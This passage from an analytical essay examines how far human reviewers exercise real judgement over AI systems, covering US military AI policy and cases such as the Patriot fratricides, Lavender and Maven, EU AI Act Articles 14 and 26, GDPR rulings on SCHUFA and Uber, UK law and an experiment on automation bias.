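The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on 5 June. It requires the national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier may still object to a use, but it may not keep the ability to enforce its objection by shutting the system off. The requirement is reasonable, since no army wants a contractor to be able to turn off its equipment during a battle. But it makes the military's own rules more important, because they become the main safeguard once the system is in use.

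The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, but did not specify what the new text should require of human judgement. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A unit could meet that definition by correcting the software after it had hit the wrong truck, which would only help prevent later mistakes.

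The deadline passed on 3 September. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 directive as current on 23 September, and no replacement appears to have been published since.

Senator Gallego (2026) had warned Hegseth in June that a rushed update could increase the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and had also asked about software that recommends targets. Congress may put part of the policy into law. On 10 June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). It would therefore make the Pentagon's phrase a legal duty but leave it undefined.

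A new text would change little if the people building the systems did not follow it. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, asked officials from 10 Pentagon AI projects about the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. The survey covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these gaps are. The gaps still matter because the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible AI strategy and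 relies on monitoring to show when a weapon needs new tests.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how limited human judgement can be when a crew has only seconds to decide. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They believed they were the target and fired.

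The British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew also lacked a direct link to the wider picture of the airspace, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. The crew were a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, because the missile would not launch without their decision, but they had almost no information with which to question what the screen showed.

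On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how a false missile track appeared on the screens and a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The commander's order led to the shot, but the commander apparently had not decided to shoot.

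The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. When friendly flights so outnumber missiles, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If the system mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones. Nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong, and an operator who saw only the warnings could not tell which.

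Under the present directive, a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt from the senior review. The rules on testing and displays would still apply, and they address much of what went wrong. However, whoever set the classification criteria months earlier had time to consider which missiles Iraq actually had, and that judgement might have saved the Tornado's crew.

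### Twenty seconds in Gaza

When software recommends targets, a person still approves each strike and usually has more time to decide than a Patriot crew. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. Six intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that a check had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval.

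The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers who gave the reported figures were unnamed, but they had used the system and described their own conduct.

One person could review 37,000 names in 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 6,167 hours, about three years of full-time work, at ten minutes each. The content of the check mattered more than its length. According to the officers, reviewers mainly confirmed that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This could reveal that a phone had passed to someone's wife, but not that the software had wrongly linked a man to an armed group, however long the reviewer looked. At the reported error rate, about 3,700 of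 the 37,000 people would have been marked in error.

This is close to the reflexive approval that the United States described in 2018. If the officers' account is accurate, a human was in the loop but exercised very little judgement.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used similar software on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence and proposes targets. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran within Maven, although the president had ordered agencies the day before the war began to stop using the company's technology.

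The staffing formula from the container port gives a first idea of what 1,000 approvals in a day require:

| Time for each target | Total work | Reviewers needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Less than one |
| 86 seconds | 24 hours | One |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | Seven |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 |

A single reviewer working without rest would have 86 seconds for each target. Spending ten minutes on each target would take seven reviewers working around the clock, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The US military could easily find 21 people, so the number of strikes does not prove that the reviews were hasty. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets weeks before the war, as armies normally do before a planned campaign. That would allow much more time for each, but the information could be out of date by the day of the attack.

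Out-of-date information is one suspected cause of a mistaken US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab that killed about 120 children. NOTUS reports that US data had labelled the school a military facility. Press accounts citing US officials also attribute the strike to ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

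The suspected causes would need different remedies. If the record was old, the reviewer needed recent pictures. If someone gave a warning and nobody acted on it, the reviewer needed the authority to stop the strike and a reason to use it. Too much trust in the software would be automation bias, which more pictures might not correct.

The arithmetic cannot show whether a reviewer had independent information. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. Reviewers who only compare the software's proposals with the database it used will find no discrepancy and approve all 10, whether they take 20 seconds or an hour. If reviewers with satellite images from the previous week noticed four-fifths of such errors, they would stop eight. An inquiry into Minab should therefore establish where the reviewer's information came from before asking how long the review took.

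Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive may not apply to Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to point out potential targets to an operator, so whether it covers Maven depends on whether the software and the missile count as one system.

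*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The case for this is strong because a missile that chooses between tanks may now need two rounds of approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials, while software that proposes 1,000 targets a day may need neither. The software's users must still follow other rules, including the law of war. But the directive's requirements on testing, displays and training would be at least as useful for a system that influences every strike in a campaign as for a missile.

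### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase refers to AI in general and does not mention weapons or targets.

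Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their published accounts. Their statement specified which decision humans should control, whereas Bessent's word, "involved", would cover both an officer who spent an hour checking a target against new satellite images and one who spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man.

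## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and oversight built into the product

The Pentagon's directive requires weapons designers to leave room for human judgement. The EU AI Act of 2024 similarly requires civilian products to be designed for "human oversight", in which people monitor a system in use and can disregard, correct or stop it. The requirement covers high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest product rules and include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

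The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 sets out what the provider must build into the system, and Article 26 sets out whom the deployer must put in charge of overseeing it.

### What the provider must make possible

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, official online text) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. It does not require anyone to watch continuously. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, without requiring one to be present. This reading fits the provider's duty, but Article 26 separately requires the deployer to appoint someone to oversee the system.

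Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can easily foresee that some recruiters will accept hiring software's top ten names without reading the applications. It would therefore struggle to defend a poor design by arguing that a diligent recruiter would have caught the error.

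Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In hiring software, for example, the provider could build in a screen that holds back rejection letters until a recruiter confirms them, and could require the deployer to have two recruiters read every rejected application. *Recital 73*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that some systems should have built-in constraints they cannot override. These constraints are set in advance, like the limits in the UN weapons texts. The recital helps interpret the Act but creates no duty by itself.

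Article 14(3) seems to require stronger oversight of more autonomous systems, although greater autonomy usually leaves people with less to do and less time to do it. The article does not settle what happens when a system is risky enough to need a human who can intervene but acts too fast for anyone to do so. A strict reading would bar the provider from selling such a system, while a lenient one would let the provider rely on limits set in advance.

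### Five abilities

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong
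- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Awareness of a bias is much harder for an inspector to check than a stop button. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They found little in the drafting history to explain the choice. An opinion of the European Parliament had cited experiments and warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, but the recitals of the final Act do not repeat this.

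The law also needs more from an overseer than awareness. A recruiter may know that people trust scores too much and still skip the low-ranked applications late on a Friday. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests that providers include a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether its users notice. This measures how many errors users catch instead of what they know.

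The words "safe state" matter because stopping a system can do harm. One of AESIA's examples is a smart insulin pump. If the software misreads a patient's blood sugar, someone must be able to stop it from setting the dose, but a pump that delivers nothing for hours could also endanger the patient. A safer design might return to a fixed dose that a doctor chose beforehand. An automated car's minimum risk manoeuvre serves the same purpose.

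### Two people for a face match

The article's strictest rule, in paragraph 5, covers remote biometric identification, which compares a person's face or other features, usually at a distance, with a database of many people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, both people are gates, because the deployer may not act on the match if either of them does nothing.

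The requirement that reviewers work "separately" matters because a second reviewer adds little if both make the same mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer can see that the first has agreed, or if the picture shows a close lookalike, both could confirm nearly one in ten.

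The rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies when the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of this technology, and a wrong match can do the most harm when they act on it. Some protection remains when police search recorded footage, because Article 26 forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They still need some basis besides the match, but they don't need two people to verify it.

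### The people the deployer must appoint

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is a better answer to the question of who controls the system than most of the texts on vehicles and weapons give. An employee who can see that a ranking is wrong but needs a director's signature to change it does not have the authority that the article requires.

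Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk (as the Act defines it) even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 26 sets no number of overseers and no minimum time for a review. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's measures. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show that someone has been given the role, but not that they have time for it.

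Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the division of duties between provider and deployer does not match the causes of automation bias. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, because EU product law traditionally regulates whoever makes the product. But the bias occurs when the deployer's staff use the system, and research traces it to motivation and organisation as well as design. Even an excellent warning from the provider can fail to influence a manager who expects 60 reviews an hour. The deployer's duty to provide "necessary support" might cover that manager's conduct, though the article does not define support.

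### What changed after the 2021 proposal

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act already included the word "effectively" and a list of five abilities in Article 14. The web page *EU AI Act human oversight* calls the proposal thinner than the final law, which is true mainly of the deployer's duties. Several smaller changes to Article 14's wording also affect what oversight means.

| Subject | Proposal of 2021 | Final Act |
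|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "Fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | "Properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Malfunctions | Detect and address them "as soon as possible" | Detect and address them |
| Strength of the measures | No general scale | Commensurate with risk, autonomy and context |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | The same, with a halt "in a safe state" |
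| Biometric matches | Two people verify and confirm | Two competent people do so separately, with an exception for police, migration and border authorities |
| Deployer's staff | Competence mentioned only in a recital | A binding duty to assign competent people with authority and support |

The change from "fully" to "properly" reflects that nobody fully understands a large machine-learning model, including the people who built it. An inspector who read the old wording literally could have failed almost every such system. The new wording requires as much understanding as the job needs, which is more realistic but leaves more room for argument. SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* still quotes the old phrase as though it were the law.

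The final text dropped "as soon as possible", the article's only words about speed. The phrase was vague, but it would have let an authority ask why an overseer took a week to notice a fault that was visible on the first day. Any time limit must now come from the requirement that measures be proportionate, or from technical standards.

Two of the changes strengthen the text. The addition of a safe state addresses the danger that a stop button can create, and the new duty on deployers addresses the need for a competent supervisor, which no product can supply itself. The biometric exception weakens the text by exempting the authorities that wanted to avoid the rule.

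### Ranking 2,000 job applicants

Suppose an employer advertises 20 jobs and receives 2,000 applications. It uses software that scores every applicant, puts the top 100 on a shortlist and drafts rejection letters to the other 1,900. Software that ranks applicants in this way is high-risk under the Act. Article 14 does not prescribe particular features for it, but a provider and an employer could reasonably meet their duties like this:

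| Ability | What the provider builds | What the employer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the limits | A warning that tests included few foreign degrees, and an alert if one group's rejection rate jumps | A recruiter who knows the job and has studied the warning |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A forced-error mode, and an option to read an application before seeing its score | Training, regular tests and enough time |
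| Interpret the output | Reasons for each score, and a notice when scores are almost equal | Someone who knows that number 101 may be as good as number 100 |
| Reverse the output | A control that moves an applicant onto the shortlist before any letter goes out | Authority to use it without a manager's approval |
| Stop the system | A pause that holds every letter and keeps every application | A named person who may pause the whole process |

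The number of staff needed depends on how much the recruiters read. At five minutes each, 2,000 applications take 167 hours, a little over a week for four people working full time. The employer probably bought the software to avoid that work. Reading only the shortlist takes about 8 hours, but then no human looks at the 1,900 people the software rejected, who are the most likely to be hurt by an error.

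A compromise is to read the shortlist and a random sample of 200 rejected applications, which takes 25 hours. If the software wrongly rejected 38 people, or 2 per cent of the 1,900, the sample would contain about four of them on average. The chance that it contains at least one is over 98 per cent. If recruiters recognise only half of the wrongly rejected applicants they read, the chance that they notice at least one is about 87 per cent.

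Sampling of this kind can reveal a problem with the ranking, but it helps the other 34 or so people only if someone then stops the rejection letters before they go out and reopens the applications. If the software sends rejections within minutes of each application, the recruiter can still formally reverse a decision, but the applicant may already have taken another job.

Article 14 does not require a human to read every application, so an employer could probably defend the compromise. The provider could set a stricter standard in its instructions, such as five minutes for each application and a sample of 200, and the employer would have to follow it because Article 26 requires deployers to use the system as instructed. But a provider that requires 25 hours of reading may lose the sale to one that requires only "appropriate review".

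### Weapons, vehicles and port cranes

Much of the technology in the earlier debates on human control lies outside Article 14. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU product law therefore does not require software that picks targets for an army to give its overseers any of the five abilities. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so the Act can apply if a police force uses the same software to search for suspects.

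Article 14 covers vehicles only indirectly. The EU's laws on vehicle type approval are listed in Section B of the Act's first annex. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, leaves only a few of the Act's provisions in force for high-risk systems in products under Section B laws, and Article 14 is not one of them. When the Commission writes detailed rules under the vehicle laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". According to the recitals, sectoral laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

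That wording is weaker than a duty to comply. The Commission could take Article 14 into account and conclude that the UN rules on handovers and safe stops are already sufficient. For now, someone in a self-driving car has whatever power to intervene the vehicle rules provide. This arrangement does spare carmakers from following two sets of rules for the same controls, and vehicle regulators know more about braking distances than the AI Act's drafters did.

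The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, so the automated cranes at the invented container port would now come mainly under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The legislators gave a firmer instruction for machinery. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the regulation that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including its oversight rules. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

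Medical devices stay directly under the Act, but some of its requirements may not fully apply to them. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, because a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. Medical device law may therefore set part of an insulin pump maker's oversight duty, and a hospital will have to read both laws to know what its staff must be able to do.

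### A duty that has not started

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed it, taking effect on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

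The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The Commission had first wanted the duties to start a fixed period after standards or other guidance became available, and no later than the same two dates, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Under the fixed dates, the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished.

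Many systems will remain exempt even after the relevant date, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before that date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, selling one unit in time is enough to exempt later sales of the same model. Ranking software first sold in November 2027 could therefore reach new employers for years without meeting Article 14, and those employers would have no duties under Article 26 either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Software companies update their products often, which may bring many systems under the Act, depending on how authorities interpret "significant".

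The Omnibus also relaxed a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus kept the stricter duty to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary competence and training.

Draft guidelines from May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk. IAPP's article shows why companies want this guidance, since a chatbot that answers employees' general questions and one that ranks applicants may look alike to their users. The Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for those guidelines.

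The most detailed account of oversight will probably come from a European standard. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The standard is voluntary, but if the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

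The draft's table of contents lists clauses on several things that Article 14 omits, including a "reaction timeframe", overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It sorts oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. The last category would let some reviews take place after the system has acted, which is oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense but may come too late for the person affected. For biometric systems, the draft has clauses on keeping reviewers independent and on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches.

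The standard is meant for every sector, so it is unlikely to set a number of seconds or a number of applications per hour. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the same draft, describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. A company that only buys ranking software may find less guidance in it on how many recruiters to employ.

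A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission is not transparent or accountable when it develops standards for the Act. The Commission had said that it does not directly receive the standards committee's agendas and minutes, and that it holds no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Private committees normally write standards for products such as lifts and toys, but the complaint has more force for human oversight, because the committee may in practice decide how much error a person must be able to catch before a system may be used to rank job applicants or identify faces.

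### Whether "effectively" is a test that anyone can enforce

Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. To impose such a fine, an authority will have to show that oversight was not effective, and scholars disagree about whether authorities can show this.

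Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. They compare checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have heard of automation bias, but this does not show that anybody catches errors. An empirical test measures whether overseers using the system notice bad outputs and correct them. That is the right thing to measure, but the test needs specialists and may have to be repeated when the software or the staff change, and the results may not carry over to another workplace.

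Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that automation bias is hard to prove. To show that a recruiter gave in to it, an authority must know what the unbiased decision would have been. The authority knows this in a test with planted errors, but in real recruitment there is often no correct list of the best 100 applicants, so a recruiter who agrees with every ranking might be biased or might be using good software. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring people to be aware of it.

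Baum and Laux view the word "effectively" more favourably. They argue that it demands more than the presence of a human, so Article 14 can protect people better than a rule that merely puts someone in the loop. On their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared and able to intervene to reduce the risks substantially. However, they accept that there is no objective threshold for "safe enough".

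Article 14 sets no threshold for "effectively", but the word is still enforceable in extreme cases. Courts regularly apply words such as "reasonable" and "safe" without a threshold, often by ruling out clear failures. If the employer gave one recruiter two hours to review all 2,000 applications, the recruiter had 3.6 seconds for each. An authority could reject that arrangement without a psychological study, and could do the same with a reverse button that stops working once the letters have been sent.

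Testing oversight by planting errors gives much weaker evidence when recruiters catch some of the errors and miss others. Suppose an authority plants 20 errors and the recruiters catch 14, or 70 per cent. With so few errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 per cent. Planting 200 errors would narrow the range to about 64 to 76 per cent, but it would take far longer, and the Act does not specify whether 70 per cent is enough. The authority must also count the good decisions that recruiters wrongly reversed, because someone who rejects every output will catch all the errors.

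*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the duty to record events and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. An entry that reads "approved, 14:03" shows that someone clicked, but an investigator would also want to know whether the recruiter opened the application, saw the reasons for the score and could still stop the letter.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the rules apply, only contracts, if anything, determine whether the human fallback is real. That is slightly overstated, since data protection and discrimination law already apply to recruitment software. But an employer buying such software today can put a forced-error test and a minimum detection rate into the purchase contract, which would give its recruiters a pass mark that Article 14 does not contain.

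## Courts and experiments on whether a human reviewer makes a difference

Courts have already had to decide when a human's part in an automated decision is real, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. They will not have to interpret "effectively" in Article 14 of the AI Act until that duty starts in December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a typical example.

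A company may still take such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The scope of Article 22 depends on the meaning of "solely". If any human involvement took a decision outside the article, a company could avoid it by paying someone to click "approve".

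European data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the case law, summarises their test as requiring more than symbolic human intervention, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 26 of the AI Act requires similar qualities of overseers, but under Article 22 of the GDPR they help determine whether a decision counts as automated. A company whose reviewers fail the test has been taking automated decisions, and it may have had no right to take them.

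The Dutch regulator went further in July 2025 with guidance that requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This addition is sensible because a reviewer who sees only the algorithm's inputs and score has little basis for reaching a different answer.

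### A credit score that was already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan by one lender. She then asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

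The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, so that it plays a "determining role" in granting credit. The ruling applied even though another company formally refused the loan.

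The judges wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank counted as taking a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score. A lender that often approved applicants with low scores could argue that its own staff made the decisions. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and it did not need to examine what any bank employee had done with a score.

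The same reasoning could apply to the software that ranked 2,000 job applicants. If recruiters reject nearly everyone outside the top 100, the ranking plausibly plays the determining role, even when a recruiter signs every rejection letter.

### Two reviewers and one interview at Uber

Judges in Amsterdam looked more closely at the reviewers in a case about Uber, which had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software flagged suspicious behaviour, and two members of a risk team then had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 a lower court accepted this as human intervention, according to *March 2021*, a case summary by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects information on labour law.

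On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a set of London barristers, one of whom advised the drivers' lawyer. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the court's reasons. Uber's internal protocols told staff to look at facts beyond the software's output, but the company did not explain how its staff had influenced these decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible.

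An interview can bring in information that the software lacks. A driver might explain that a suspicious detour avoided a closed road. Two employees who look at the same fraud alert may make the same mistake, and the AI Act's rule on face matches has this weakness too. An interview does not prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome, but it is better evidence than a protocol. Uber could also have described its reviewers' record, but it gave the court no examples or figures of cases they had examined, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

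In linked rulings, the court also treated other processes at Uber and its competitor Ola as automated decisions, including one that estimated how likely a driver was to be committing fraud. Drivers subject to such decisions can demand to know which factors the company considered and how much weight each had. But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. The limit also means that a company that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to give the driver this explanation.

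The Dutch regulator has since fined Uber €824.99 million over other account closures, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Dutch regulator found no human intervention when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and plans to appeal. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the regulator's facts are right, this case is legally simpler than the one in 2023, because there was no human review to assess.

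### "No meaningful human involvement" in UK law

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* puts a version of the regulators' test into statute. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Parliament adopted the word "meaningful" for decisions about matters such as loans and jobs at about the time that diplomats in Geneva were moving away from it in the weapons talks.

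The Act lets a minister decide by regulation whether there "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case (Part 5, *Data protection and privacy*). Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention uses the same deeming technique. A minister could use the power to exclude token checks, or to count a ten-second check as meaningful.

Failing the test now has milder consequences than under the old British rule. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", which took effect on 5 February 2026. In many cases a company may now automate a significant decision if it informs the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and gives them access to human intervention. A human may therefore become involved only after the decision, and only for people who complain.

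The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, emphasises in its draft guidance that human involvement must be active, not tokenistic, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. After speaking with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO concluded that many of those who automate recruitment probably take solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for local government, adds that review should be timely, which matters when a council may already have stopped someone's benefits.

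Courts and regulators examine whether reviewers have the power, competence and information to change a decision. A reviewer with all three can still make decisions worse, and only experiments or careful audits can show whether that happens.

### What 1,411 professionals did with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest such experiments, with people who hire or lend for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan's proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers then trained software to predict these results from each applicant's profile. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version ignored both.

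In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Of these, 460 professionals worked alone, 474 saw recommendations from the fair software and 477 from the generic software. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

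The warning did not protect the applicants, as professionals followed the generic software, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair software. Professionals who worked without software tended to favour women. Those who used the fair software showed no such preference, and those who used the generic software discriminated against women and Italians.

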